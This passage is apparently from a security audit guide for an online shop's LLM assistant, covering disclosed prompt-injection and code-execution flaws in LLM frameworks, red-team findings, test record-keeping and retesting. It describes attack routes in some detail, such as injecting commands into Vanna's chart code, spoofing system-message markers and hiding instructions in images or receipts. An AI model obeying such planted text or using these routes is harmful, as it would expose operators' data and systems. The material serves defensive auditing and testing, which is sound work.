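The configuration may differ too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants built on the same underlying model. An early variant, tested with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests from a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. Within about two weeks, variants of "GPT-6.2 Astra" had therefore produced very different results on the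 same test. The shop should ask its supplier which safeguards apply to the service it buys, because they may differ from those in the published test.

The operator's instructions also affect the results. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases. When the model also received a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate fell to 8.0%. These were not jailbreak tests, but they show how much a few paragraphs from the operator can matter. A badly written system prompt could presumably do a comparable amount of harm.

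The assessor can therefore use the system card to decide what to focus on, perhaps spending less time on weapons and more on delivery notes. To check the toaster rule, the shop has to test the finished assistant, with its own prompt, filters and tools, and let the testers try again after each refusal.

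## What disclosures, outside reviews and surveys show about deployed systems

Most of the attacks described so far took place on copies that researchers had set up. For products in everyday use, an auditor has to rely mainly on published vulnerability records, outside reviews and surveys. A published flaw usually has a CVE number, an identifier that lets customers check whether a fix covers the version they run. The number is good evidence that the flaw existed in that version, but not of how many similar products share it.

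### LangChain's maths and database tools

NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes flaws that the company's red team found in add-ons for LangChain, the framework behind the Lisbon job site. One add-on, llm_math, answered maths questions by having the model write Python code and then running it. Its developers relied on the prompt's wording to keep the model to maths. A user could get their own code executed by telling the model to repeat it. Another add-on, SQLDatabaseChain, had the same weakness with database queries. In both cases the attacker submitted the text as an ordinary question, and nothing adequately checked the model's output before it reached the interpreter or the database.

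Someone reported the llm_math flaw publicly on January 30, 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE number at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not yet dealt with it. For about two months, the flaw was described publicly on GitHub but had no CVE record, so scanners that rely on those records could not detect it. The flaw eventually received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and LangChain blocked NVIDIA's exploit in version 0.0.141.

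The database flaw took longer to address. On July 31, LangChain (2023) announced that it had moved every component with a CVE number into a separate package, langchain_experimental. MITRE's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023) and GitLab's *CVE-2023-32785* (2023) are apparently two records of the same flaw, and both list versions before 0.0.247 as vulnerable. Moving a component doesn't add a check to it, so a company that upgraded LangChain and then installed the new package to keep its database feature could pass a version check while still running the model's SQL unchecked. To detect this, an auditor needs the list of components the application imports and the permissions of its database account.

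### Chart code in Vanna and PandasAI

Vanna is a Python library that works much like the shop's assistant. It turns a question into an SQL query, runs the query, has the model write code to chart the results and runs that code too. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), from the security company JFrog, explains how the company's researchers used the charting step to run their own commands. The article also promotes a code scanner that JFrog sells, but it shows the vulnerable lines, so readers can check the finding.

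The database rejected anything but a valid query, so the researchers couldn't send the model an instruction on its own. They instead asked for a query that only printed a sentence, which contained an instruction for the model to put a certain command at the top of its script. Vanna included the text of that query in its next prompt, which asked the model for chart code. The model followed the instruction, and Vanna passed the script to Python's exec function.

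A restricted database account would not have stopped this attack, because the query read no records. Even if the shop fully repaired the kettle flaw, it could still be open to the same trick through its chart scripts. GitLab's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024) gives the root cause as the lack of a sandbox for model-written code. *CVE-2024-5565 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), adds that charts were on by default. The flaw has two numbers because two researchers found it independently.

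Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to hardening an installation. The guide protects only users who follow it, so an auditor should ask for the sandbox settings and the chart option's value in production, then run the empty-file test from a chart request.

PandasAI, another library for asking questions about data, did have protections. According to *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, the library blocked certain Python modules, kept lists of what was allowed and had measures against jailbreaks. NVIDIA's red team got past all of these in version 2.4.3 and earlier. The input was again a chat message and the sink a Python interpreter. The library still ran whatever code got through the filters. The bypass is consistent with the experiments in which researchers got past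 lists of forbidden terms.

The developer, SinaptikAI, added a security option with three values (standard, advanced and none) and released a sandbox. An up-to-date version number therefore shows only that these protections are available. The shop would also have to produce the running system's configuration file and that file's change history, since someone may have set the option to "none" to get a chart to work.

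### Database tools that were not read-only

Many newer assistants reach their databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. A small program called an MCP server passes the model's requests to the database. Several of these servers offer a read-only mode, which an auditor might reasonably accept as a control.

AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud business, reports that the read-only mode could fail in its server for MySQL databases. The input was an SQL statement and the sink was the database. Under certain conditions, comments inside the statement got it past a check that should have blocked it. AWS fixed the check in version 1.0.23. It also says that the read-only mode is only a best-effort safeguard and that the real limit is the MySQL account's permissions.

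Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774* describes a similar flaw in ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and MySQL. Its read-only tool compared the whole request with a weak list of forbidden terms, then ran the request on a connection that accepted several statements at once. An attacker could send a harmless read followed by a statement that changed the data.

These cases conflict with the Lisbon results, in which a query checker stopped every deletion and change. The Lisbon attacks were designed mainly to fool a language model, whereas Sawicki attacked the checker by looking for SQL that it and the database would treat differently. A checker that has blocked a thousand chatbot attacks may never have been tested this way, so the shop should have someone who knows its database well try to get SQL past the checker by hand.

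An export of the database account's permissions would have exposed both gaps. For MySQL, the auditor should also look for the FILE privilege, which AWS advises customers not to grant unless they need it. An account with this privilege can read and write files on the database server, even if it can't change any tables.

Incomplete checks can be hard to spot in a code review. PolicyLayer, a vendor of tools for coding agents, summarises research by Tomer Peled of the security company Akamai on three MCP servers. The server for the Apache Doris database validated four of its five parameters and placed the fifth, the database name, directly in front of the query. A reviewer who saw the four checks could easily have assumed that the fifth parameter was checked too.

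### A public bug report as the way in

Coding agents often run automatically when someone posts an issue (a bug report or request) on a software project's page, and anyone can post one on a public project. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that researchers used a single malicious issue against automated workflows built on Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and an OpenAI coding agent. The attacks could run code, steal credentials and make it possible to tamper with software that other people install.

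All three companies released mitigations, and Anthropic issued several patches and CVE-2026-54316. Organisations that had copied the default configuration into their own workflows could still be at risk. Judging by the recommended remedies, the weak points were excessive permissions and poor isolation. The workflow file is the best record to ask for, because it shows who can trigger the agent and which passwords and keys the agent can use. An auditor should compare it with the log of a real run.

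Unlike the attacks on coding editors, these attacks didn't need a rule file, so text from a stranger can be enough. The demonstrations don't show how often the attacks work, since a demonstration has to succeed only once.

Vendors don't always tell users when they fix a flaw. Poireault (2026) reports in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that the makers of the coding agent OpenCode fixed a critical code-execution flaw without announcing it. Researchers at Pillar Security warned that users of older versions didn't know they were at risk. Microsoft, by contrast, published a detailed account of the attack on the Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-26030.

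Disclosure counts can be too high or too low. LangChain's database flaw and Vanna's chart flaw each appear twice, and a flaw fixed without an announcement might not appear at all. The 7,714 incidents behind OWASP's 2026 ranking come largely from records of this kind.

### Lilli, where nobody had to fool the model

In March 2026, a security start-up reported an SQL injection in Lilli, the AI platform that the consultancy McKinsey built for its staff. The attack did not require manipulating the model, although headlines called it an AI hack.

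*How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* is CodeWall's own account of the attack. CodeWall sells automated attack testing, and it pointed its AI agent at McKinsey on February 28. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where other programs can call an application, and 22 of them required no login. One of those 22 stored users' search queries. It passed the values to the database as parameters but joined the field names directly into the SQL. The agent noticed its own field names in the database's error messages, which suggested that its text was reaching the query. After 15 more attempts, the agent retrieved live data.

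The input was the field names in a web request, and the sink was the production database. Lilli's endpoint had neither a login check nor a fixed list of permitted field names. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, points out that parameters protect values but not table and column names. A reviewer who checked only that the search text was passed as a parameter would have approved this code. D'Angelo co-founded Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for LLM applications, and might have been expected to blame the model.

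CodeWall says it could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 728,000 files. McKinsey (2026) confirms the vulnerability but says it fixed the problem within hours, and that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed confidential client information. Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* quotes a person close to McKinsey as saying that the files were stored separately and "never at risk", so CodeWall may have had only their names.

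Both accounts could be largely true. CodeWall counts what an attacker could have reached, whereas McKinsey describes what someone did reach, according to the investigation. CodeWall also says it read no more than it needed to confirm the flaws. But it didn't publish its exact requests, so, as D'Angelo notes, nobody can independently confirm the totals from the public record. A large number helps CodeWall find customers, while McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, has an interest in a small one.

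For an auditor, the earlier tests matter more than the number of messages. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the flaw for more than two years. CodeWall also ran ZAP, a widely used web scanner, which found nothing. McKinsey's statement doesn't mention the earlier tests, so the claim about them rests on Price's word. If Price is right, McKinsey could have shown an auditor two years of clean reports. A list of all endpoints showing which ones require a login would have been better evidence. The auditor could have compared it with the endpoints in the test reports and called a few without logging in.

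The flaw could also have let an attacker subvert Lilli's safety guidelines without a jailbreak, by deleting rules from its system prompts. According to CodeWall, the database held 95 sets of system prompts and model settings, and the injection allowed writing as well as reading. Whether such a change leaves a log trail depends on the installation, although CodeWall says it leaves none. A database can log updates, and a company can compare the live prompt with an approved copy every hour. If the shop keeps the toaster rule in a database, it needs one of these checks, and its assistant's account should not have permission to edit the rule.

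### What outside reviewers found

Disclosures concern the products that someone happened to examine, while a review starts from a list of products and can also report on those with no published flaws.

Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, audited 25 widely used open-source AI projects, including LangChain, Ollama and AutoGPT, in late 2024 and early 2025. Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work, paid for the audit, and the auditors did not coordinate with the projects' maintainers beforehand. They spent only four hours on each project's code, 100 hours in all, and found 10 flaws specific to AI. They don't say how the flaws were spread across the projects, so the share of projects that were vulnerable can't be calculated from the total.

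Thirteen of the 25 projects had at least one CVE from the previous two years. The auditors looked for signs of earlier security work on the other 12 and found none. Sixteen projects had no security policy, which left researchers without clear instructions for reporting a flaw. If a supplier tells the shop that its framework has no known vulnerabilities, the shop should therefore ask who has looked for them.

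The audit also recorded how the projects checked their own code:

| Practice | Projects out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Ran no security scan of their source code | 19 |
| Scanned every change | 1 |
| Used components with known vulnerabilities | 20 |
| Used 100 or more vulnerable components | 5 |
| Updated components automatically | 11 |
| Consistently reviewed all proposed changes | 0 |

In a few projects, most of the vulnerable components were in example code that customers probably wouldn't deploy. The figures are also about two years old, and popular projects may have improved since. Even so, the figures are a reason for the shop to scan the libraries it uses instead of assuming the maintainers do.

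One of the 10 flaws resembles SQL injection. The application joined users' messages and its own system messages into one text, with markers showing where each began and ended. It didn't remove those markers from what users typed, so a user could type them to end their message early and start a fake system message. Ordinary code can prevent this by removing the markers from user input, although the model might still obey an instruction in a plain user message.

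Another flaw, in an application that answered questions about uploaded documents, had no such repair. A planted document could make the application give harmful health advice or leave other documents out of its answer. The auditors could demonstrate the harm but couldn't trace it to a line of code, so a clean code scan would have been no evidence that the flaw was absent.

None of the AI-specific flaws that Korczynski and Korczynski describe involved running the model's output, but NVIDIA puts this first among its red team's three most significant findings from dozens of AI applications. The choice of products probably explains much of the difference, since eight of the 25 open-source projects were tools for training models, while NVIDIA's team looked at applications. Four hours may also be too short to follow a model's reply through a large framework.

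NVIDIA says developers often use `exec` to draw charts and later extend it to calculations, data analysis or building SQL queries. It recommends allowing only a fixed set of functions, with a sandbox if the application must run new code. It doesn't say how many of its applications had the flaw. The team examined them before release, so many of these flaws may never have reached a customer.

NVIDIA's other two main findings concern stolen data. The first is that applications that search company documents often copy them into a separate store, which may not keep the original permissions. Some applications fill the store using an account that can read everything. Others update permissions late, so an employee who loses access to a document in the morning might still get it through the assistant that afternoon. An auditor can test this by removing a test user's access and asking the same question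 again at intervals. The second is that some chat windows load images from addresses in the model's reply, which can leak data. NVIDIA's team was still finding this leak although researchers had known of it since 2023, and OWASP's 2026 list also covers it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report a similar mixture of old and new flaws at Microsoft. One AI product that processed videos used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video program. A specially made video file could make the server contact internal systems, a flaw that testing the model would not have found. The product team updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

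In another operation, the team tested a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused dangerous requests typed as text but often complied when the same instructions appeared on an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods like this often work at least as well as mathematically optimised attacks. Microsoft was reviewing its own products and chose which five cases to publish, so the paper is useful for test ideas but doesn't show how common each flaw is.

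### How many findings are serious, and how many get fixed?

Testing firms are in the best position to estimate how common these vulnerabilities are in deployed systems because they see many systems, but they also profit if the estimate is alarming. Kroll, a consultancy that sells AI security testing, says in *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) that it completed over 100 assessments involving generative AI in 2025. It reports that these assessments "frequently" found prompt injection, but it doesn't say in how many systems, how many of the findings were serious or how many clients fixed them.

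Kroll's individual cases are more informative. A retailer's application checked photographs of receipts and issued refunds automatically. The testers added text to the picture of an invoice and got the application to approve a refund that it should have referred to a member of staff. The finding was serious because the application had permission to pay. The same trick on a system that only sorted receipts would have cost very little. At an online pharmacy, the testers got past a content filter and made the assistant give inaccurate information about drugs.

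Percentages from a testing firm need careful reading even when it does publish them. Suppose a firm reports 200 LLM findings, of which 50 were serious, and says clients fixed 20 of the serious ones. The repair rate is 40%, but the other 30 might include:

- flaws that the client ignored
- flaws that the client repaired without paying for a retest
- prompt injections that the client can't eliminate but has made harmless by restricting an account
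- findings from last week

The firm's clients also differ from other companies in that they have paid for a test, perhaps because they take security seriously or because a customer demanded one after an incident. If the firm that rates the severity of the findings also sells the follow-up work, an auditor should read a few of the findings rated serious before relying on the total.

Surveys are limited by what respondents know. Kroll cites a figure that almost eight in ten companies report using generative AI. A manager can reliably say whether the company uses it, but may not know whether a developer fixed a particular flaw or only closed the ticket. A survey on repairs therefore records what respondents believe, and the PCAOB's rule that asking staff is not enough applies no matter how many managers respond.

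The kind of proof an organization needs for a named flaw depends on how the maintainer responded. In these cases, the responses ranged from a full patch to no change.

| Maintainer's response | Examples | What the shop has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired the code | LangChain's llm_math, AWS's MySQL server, Apache Doris | The version that is actually running |
| Moved the component to another package | LangChain's database tool | The components the application imports |
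| Added an optional protection | PandasAI's security setting; a login layer for Apache Pinot's server | The setting in production and its change history |
| Published advice | Vanna | The shop's own sandbox, and a test of it |
| Declined to make a change | Alibaba's database server, which exposed information without a login | A control of the shop's own, or proof that it has removed the product |

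The Pinot and Alibaba examples come from PolicyLayer's summary of the Akamai research. Only the update in the first row removes the flaw for everyone who installs it, though a remediation survey might count the first four rows as "fixed".

### Where this evidence agrees with the experiments

The two kinds of evidence agree most clearly that running model-written code without isolation is a risk. Most of the flaws in the LLMSmith study were of this kind, as was Vanna's, and NVIDIA's team repeatedly found others in applications outside academic studies. The shop can treat an interpreter without isolation as a serious finding before anyone exploits it.

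These sources also support testing inputs beyond the chat box. Indirect attacks were much more successful than direct ones in the first Gray Swan competition, and the field cases show that attackers can also place text in receipts, pictures, documents and bug reports.

The sources seem to disagree about how sophisticated an attack has to be. Microsoft's lessons come from operations up to October 2024, when handwritten prompts often succeeded. Some newer models in the TicketOracle tests resisted such prompts, which probably accounts for much of the difference. But Kroll's testers used their own methods to get past the pharmacy's filter, and the attackers in the database experiments on GPT-5.2 also needed something more elaborate than a plain request. Simple attacks are still worth running because they take little effort, though their failure is now weaker evidence that a system is secure than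 it was in 2024.

Experiments and deployed systems differ most in the kinds of flaws found. Experiments concentrate on the model because researchers build only a small application around it, with no forgotten endpoints or outdated video software. Korczynski and Korczynski found that only one of the projects' earlier published vulnerabilities belonged to an OWASP category for AI, and even that was a traditional flaw that could lead to prompt injection. Reporting bias in vulnerability databases accounts for some of this. Even so, an assessor who has read only the experiments might test only the shop's chat window and never check which of its endpoints work without a login.

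## Which test records to keep, and for how long

An assessor can check which of the shop's endpoints were tested only if the testers recorded it. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), such records document what the testers did and let someone repeat an attack after a repair to see whether it still works. Repeating an attack takes more detail than many test reports contain, so a good standard for the whole file is that a competent stranger could rerun the tests without asking the original testers anything.

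| Record | Question it answers | What to include |
|---|---|---|
| System and sink inventory | Where can model output run, and with whose permissions? | Diagram, endpoints, tools, accounts, and every shell, interpreter and database connection |
| Threat model | Who might attack, by what route, and to get what? | Attackers, ways in, harms, and attacks the team decided not to try |
| Test plan | What counted as a pass before anyone saw a result? | Scope, number of attempts, stopping rule, pass marks, approver and date |
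| Versions | What exactly did the team test? | Model identifier, full system prompt, tools, filters, settings and permissions |
| Attack sets | What did the testers try, and how did they choose it? | Source, number of different attacks, languages, method of selection |
| Full transcripts | What went into the model and what came out? | Every message, retrieved passage, tool call and error, with times |
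| Database and process logs | What did the computers do? | Queries, programs started, files created, network requests |
| Grader checks | How accurate is the count of breaches? | The grader's version and instructions, staff decisions, disagreements |
| Findings | What failed, and how badly? | Weakness, impact, severity and the reason for that severity |
| Fixes | What changed, and who approved it? | The code or configuration before and after, with dates |
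| Retests | Does the attack still work? | The old attacks and some new ones, run on the repaired version |
| Accepted risks | Who decided to live with the remainder? | Named approver, reason, expiry date |
| Testers' independence | Did the testers have a reason to find nothing? | Employer, earlier work on the system, terms of payment |

The inventory usually takes the longest. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants testers to trace where the model's output goes and note whether it becomes SQL, an operating-system command or program code. Testers also note whether the organisation rents each component, takes it from an open-source project or builds it, because this affects what they can inspect. A hosted model may come with limited logs and no access to its internal settings. If one model writes the search queries and another writes the answers, each needs its own inventory entry.

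The plan should state how far the testers will take an attack. They might only point out that it is possible, for example because a library's version number matches a published flaw. They might gather evidence that it would probably work, or carry it out. "No vulnerabilities found" means something different in each case. The institute also wants the report to include high-risk attacks the team decided not to run for ethical, legal or social reasons. Otherwise a reader may assume the system resisted them.

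For manual tests, the institute recommends a proxy, a program between the tester and the application that records everything sent through it. This is safer than relying on testers' notes, since people tend to save only the exchanges that worked. But the proxy can't record what passes between the model and the database, so the shop also needs logs from its own servers. It should also save the full text of the system prompt, because a version number is useless once someone has overwritten that version.

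Testers often get temporary accounts and ask staff to silence alarms or relax a defence. The institute has the team announce when the attacks are over, close those accounts and restore the defences. The file should include proof of this, because the test could otherwise leave the system vulnerable and a relaxed defence changes what the results mean.

For each successful attack, the institute's report records the purpose, the text and the reply, why the testers judged it a success, the likely harm, and whether the operator's staff noticed. Many reports leave out the last item, but an SQL attack that nobody notices for a fortnight is more worrying than one that sets off an alarm within two minutes. The development managers then check the report for factual errors and write a final version that covers the effect on the business. The shop should keep both versions and the comments between them,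 because the managers could soften a finding while correcting errors.

### The Washington framework

*AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, describes AegisLLM, a tool that produces part of such a file automatically. It sends an application 279 attack prompts, taken from hacking competitions, an industry red-teaming contest and published research, and uses another model, GPT-4o, to grade the replies.

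AegisLLM saves seven fields per attempt: an identifier, the technique, the prompt, the reply, the response time, the time of the request and the server's status code, a number that indicates whether the request succeeded. The grader adds a label (success, possible or no success), a confidence score and its reasons. Without the status code, an error message can be mistaken for a refusal. If the application rejects requests because they arrive too fast, those attacks never took place. The shop would have to add fields for the model version, system prompt, retrieved documents and tool calls.

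Jannawar tested the tool on three small applications built for the evaluation, all using the same model. One had basic safety instructions, one had extra instructions against injection, and one had those instructions and searched a document store. The thesis divides the number of detections by 279 in every case, although many of the prompts have no graded reply. The last column below shows detections divided by the number of graded replies.

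| Test application | Graded "success" or "possible" | Replies with a grade | Rate in the thesis | Rate among graded replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 111 | 199 | 39.8% | 55.8% |
| Extra instructions | 38 | 197 | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Extra instructions and document search | 56 | 99 | 20.1% | 56.6% |

For the first two applications, the gap is mostly harmless, because 82 of the prompts attack document search and didn't apply. For the application with document search, 249 prompts applied and only 99 have a grade. That application looks half as vulnerable as the basic one by the thesis's method and about equally vulnerable by the other method. Choosing between the two results requires knowing what happened to the other 150 attempts, so the shop's file should account for every attempt, including those that failed for technical reasons.

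AegisLLM can also rewrite its attacks over several rounds, keeping those that score best. Jannawar reports a "breakthrough" on all three applications within three to five rounds, but ran this only once on each. A breakthrough is a score of at least 0.85 on an automatic formula and doesn't require a person to confirm a breach. Jannawar also writes that these attacks beat targets that had resisted the whole fixed library. This doesn't match the table, where fixed prompts succeeded against all three applications.

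To check the grader, two security professionals labelled 91 replies without seeing its labels, and their labels matched the grader's on 94.5% of them. Jannawar reports no case of opposite labels, but the thesis's results include two replies that the grader labelled as successes and a person labelled as failures. Much of the comparison with manual testing describes what the tool should achieve rather than what it did.

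The largest gap for this report's three classes is in the attacks, because none of the 13 prompt files is dedicated to shell or SQL injection. The prompts filed under LLM05:2025, which covers both, test for harmful or off-topic replies and for restricted documents. An assistant could pass them all and still run any SQL a customer asked for. The record layout is a reasonable starting point, but the detection rates are evidence only about three applications that the tool's author built.

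### The completed file for the order-support assistant

Every name, date and figure in this example is invented.

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and sink inventory | October 1, 2026. Two sinks: the orders database and the Python interpreter for charts. Nine endpoints, all behind a login. Outsiders can write delivery notes, reviews and uploaded files. |
| Threat model | A customer reads other people's orders, plants a command in a delivery note, or talks the assistant into repair advice. Not tested: a model that someone tampered with at the supplier. |
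| Test plan | The head of security approved it on October 2. Pass marks: no successes in 400 SQL attempts, none in 300 shell attempts, at most 5 breaches in 1,000 policy conversations. Testers complete every attempt, even after a success. |
| Versions | The supplier's dated model identifier, the system prompt's full text, the code version, and database permissions exported before each round. |
| Attack sets | Different attacks drawn at random from three larger collections, each run once per round. |
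| Full transcripts | 1,700 per round, with numbers assigned before testing began. |
| Database and process logs | Every query with the customer's identity, every script sent to the interpreter, and the server's file and network logs. |
| Grader checks | Staff read every reply the grader flagged and a random sample of 300 others. |
| Findings | SQL: critical. Shell: critical. Content policy: medium. |
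| Fixes | A restricted database account, a new sandbox, and new instructions with an output filter, all in place by November 4. |
| Retests | November 9 to 13, with the same testers and attack sets plus 50 new attacks per class, which the file reports separately. |
| Accepted risks | Ines Okafor, head of operations, accepted nine policy breaches on November 18. The acceptance expires on February 28, 2027, or when the model changes, if that is sooner. |
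| Testers' independence | Two testers from an outside firm, on a fixed fee, with no part in building the assistant. Developers could correct facts but not remove findings. |

The results were as follows.

| Test | First round | Retest | 95% upper bound after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL: another customer's order reaches the assistant | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | 0 of 400 | 0.75% |
| Shell: a planted command creates a file on the server | 2 of 300 (0.7%) | 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
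| Content policy: a reply gives at least one repair step | 31 of 1,000 (3.1%) | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 1.6% |

For a test with no successes, the bound is derived under "What a passed test can prove". For the content policy, the bound is the breach rate at which a test of 1,000 conversations has a 5% chance of producing nine or fewer breaches.

The content policy missed its pass mark of 5, so the shop recorded a fail. In the acceptance, Okafor lists all nine replies and explains why the shop didn't tighten the filter. A stricter version had refused 6% of permitted questions about cleaning and guarantees, compared with 1% for the current one. The shop could have raised the pass mark to 10 after seeing the result and reported the same nine replies as a pass. An auditor can use the plan's approval date to rule this out.

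The drops in the three counts are not equally strong evidence that the fixes worked. If a fix had made no difference, each success would have been about as likely to occur in one round as in the other. The chance that both shell successes would occur in the first round is then about one in four, so the drop from two to zero is weak evidence that the new sandbox works. The chance that all six SQL successes would occur in the first round is less than 2%, and the drop from 31 to 9 is also very unlikely to be luck.

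The logs provide better evidence for the database fix. During the retest, the model wrote seven queries for another customer's order, and the database permissions stopped all seven from returning any rows.

### How an auditor would test the file

An auditor should first check that the file is complete. Numbering the attempts in advance makes gaps visible, but the shop could have run an extra round and left it out. The model supplier's usage records for the test account come from outside the shop and would show the extra round. The number of requests recorded should be plausible for two rounds of 1,700 attempts plus the 150 new attacks. If the supplier billed for three times as many, the auditor should ask to see the other results.

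The auditor next takes a random sample of the SQL attempts and traces each one from its transcript to the database log. If 59 attempts all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the records are wrong. It's also worth tracing some logged queries back to the transcripts, because this can reveal attempts that the testers left out. There are few enough successful attacks for the auditor to read them all in full.

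The auditor then moves to reperformance and has someone rerun the six successful SQL attacks, ten times each, on both the repaired assistant and a test copy with the old database account, where some of the attacks should still work. An engineer also signs in with the new account and runs the forbidden queries by hand while the auditor watches.

Several entries in the file deserve a challenge:

- **Repeated attacks.** Suppose 60 of the 400 SQL attacks differ from others only in the customer's name. Counting the remaining 340 raises the upper bound from 0.75% to 0.88%. This hardly matters, because the claim depends mainly on the account's permissions.

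- **A canary that no longer works.** The new sandbox deletes its files after each script, so a marker file created inside it would vanish before anyone looked. The interpreter's log shows that planted commands still reached it three times in the retest. The report should therefore claim that no command created a file outside the sandbox, not that no command ran.

- **Missed breaches.** In the policy retest, the grader flagged 47 replies and staff confirmed nine. They found none in their sample of 300 from the other 953, but at 95% confidence the replies nobody read could still contain up to seven. The true count could be 16. Reading the remaining 653 replies would settle it and might take two people a day.

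- **Severity.** Eight of the nine accepted replies mention which screws hold a base in place. The ninth explains how to bypass a kettle's thermal cut-out, which could start a fire. One signature shouldn't cover both, and the auditor should ask for a separate decision on the ninth.

- **The approver.** Okafor should have authority over the assistant and answer for any harm it does. An acceptance signed by the developer who was late with the repair would carry little weight.

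To conclude that the database fix kept working after the November retest, the auditor also needs the account's change history up to the audit.

### Retention periods by source

Few rules set a period for attack tests as such. The periods below apply to particular organisations and types of record.

| Source | Who it covers | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation, which includes signed test reports and test logs, and quality-management documents | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
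| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Logs the system generates automatically in use, if the provider controls them | Long enough for the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | The same logs, if the user organisation controls them | The same |
| EU AI Act, Article 54 | EU representatives of general-purpose model providers from outside the EU | A copy of the model's technical documentation | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
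| Microsoft, version 12, item 33 | Suppliers that handle Microsoft's personal data | Change logs, with the reason for each change and the approver's name and title | The past 90 days, on request |
| Microsoft, version 12, item 37 | Suppliers whose systems process Microsoft's personal or confidential data | Patch records and monthly vulnerability scans | The past 90 days for patch records, 12 months for scans |
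| GDPR, Article 5 | Organisations that handle personal data under EU law | Anything that identifies a person | No longer than the purpose requires |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Organisations that choose to follow its guide | Red-team records | Set by the organisation's own policy |

Under the EU AI Act, a recruitment company that develops a tool for scoring CVs must keep its test logs for ten years. It can delete logs of everyday use after six months, unless the tool's purpose or another law calls for longer. These duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The shop's assistant isn't high-risk, so the Act sets no retention period for it.

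Microsoft's 90 days is the minimum that a supplier must be able to produce, and keeping only that much can lose evidence. If an engineer put the old database account back for nine days in March, a 90-day change log would no longer show it in July. Neither item mentions attack transcripts, and in the AI section Microsoft repeatedly asks for evidence "on request" without saying how far back a request can go. According to Sefchick, version 12 formally states that a supplier who fails to provide evidence can be put in red status. A supplier should therefore keep AI test records at least until it has completed the next yearly declaration.

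The shop has to choose its own periods. It could reasonably keep plans, results, findings, fixes and acceptances for as long as the tested version is in use and for three years afterwards, which covers a full ISO/IEC 42001 certification cycle. It can keep test transcripts for the same time if they contain only made-up customers. The transcripts may be irreplaceable, because nobody can rerun a test once the supplier has withdrawn the model.

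Logs of real customers' queries need a shorter retention period. Every quarter, the shop could run a script that looks for queries without the customer condition, then save the script, the counts and any exceptions. It could delete the raw log after six months. An auditor who wants to repeat the check must do so before the log is deleted, so the shop and the auditor should agree on that deadline at the start of the year.

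### What should trigger a retest

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends retesting after release when new threats appear, when the organisation adds or changes a security measure, when it trains the model further and when it edits the system prompt. It also lists drift as a reason to retest, meaning that the material the system handles has gradually become different from the material in the original test. Jannawar would make the tests a compulsory stage before release, triggered by any change to the system prompt, the model version or the documents the application searches.

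Taken literally, that last trigger would apply at the shop every time a customer writes a delivery note, because each note changes the text the assistant can search. A new place where outsiders can write is a more practical trigger. Microsoft requires suppliers to update their disclosures when an AI system gains a new use or function, reaches a new release stage, or turns out to be more or less safe than they thought. Microsoft doesn't link these events to attack tests, but each is a good reason to consider running one.

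| Change at the shop | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or an update by its supplier | All three tests in full |
| System prompt or filter | The content policy test in full, and all injection attacks that have ever worked |
| Database account, table or permission | The forbidden queries by hand, then the SQL test |
| Interpreter, sandbox or chart library | The sandbox checks without the model, then the shell test |
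| New tool, endpoint or field that outsiders can write in | The inventory, then injection tests by the new route |
| Content policy or grader | Grading of the saved transcripts, and new attacks for any new rule |
| An incident or a newly published attack | That attack and close variants |
| No change for a year | All three tests, with new attacks |

Running 1,700 attempts after every edit to the system prompt would be slow and expensive. For small edits, the shop can run the attacks that worked before plus 50 chosen at random, and save the full test for releases. The shop should record in the file which test it ran, since 50 attempts with no successes only rule out a success rate above about 6%.

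### Personal data and working attacks in the logs

A file detailed enough to repeat an attack is also useful to an attacker. Jannawar calls successful test logs a ready-made attack playbook and recommends storing them on the organisation's own systems, encrypting them, restricting access and treating them like penetration test reports. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the report to include the actual attack text and to be strictly protected.

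The shop can satisfy both by splitting the file into a main report and a restricted annex. The main report numbers each attack, describes its design and result, and records a hash of its text. The annex holds the full text of the attacks. An auditor who opens the annex can use the hashes to confirm that nobody has changed the text since the test. The annex should have a log of who opened it.

Stored attack text can also still work. If staff add old test reports to the documents that an AI assistant searches, or ask a model to summarise the evidence file, the model will read instructions written to mislead it. The annex should therefore stay out of every search index and AI tool. Jannawar also warns testers to remove planted canaries from the document store before it returns to normal use, because leftovers could appear in replies to real users and leak information.

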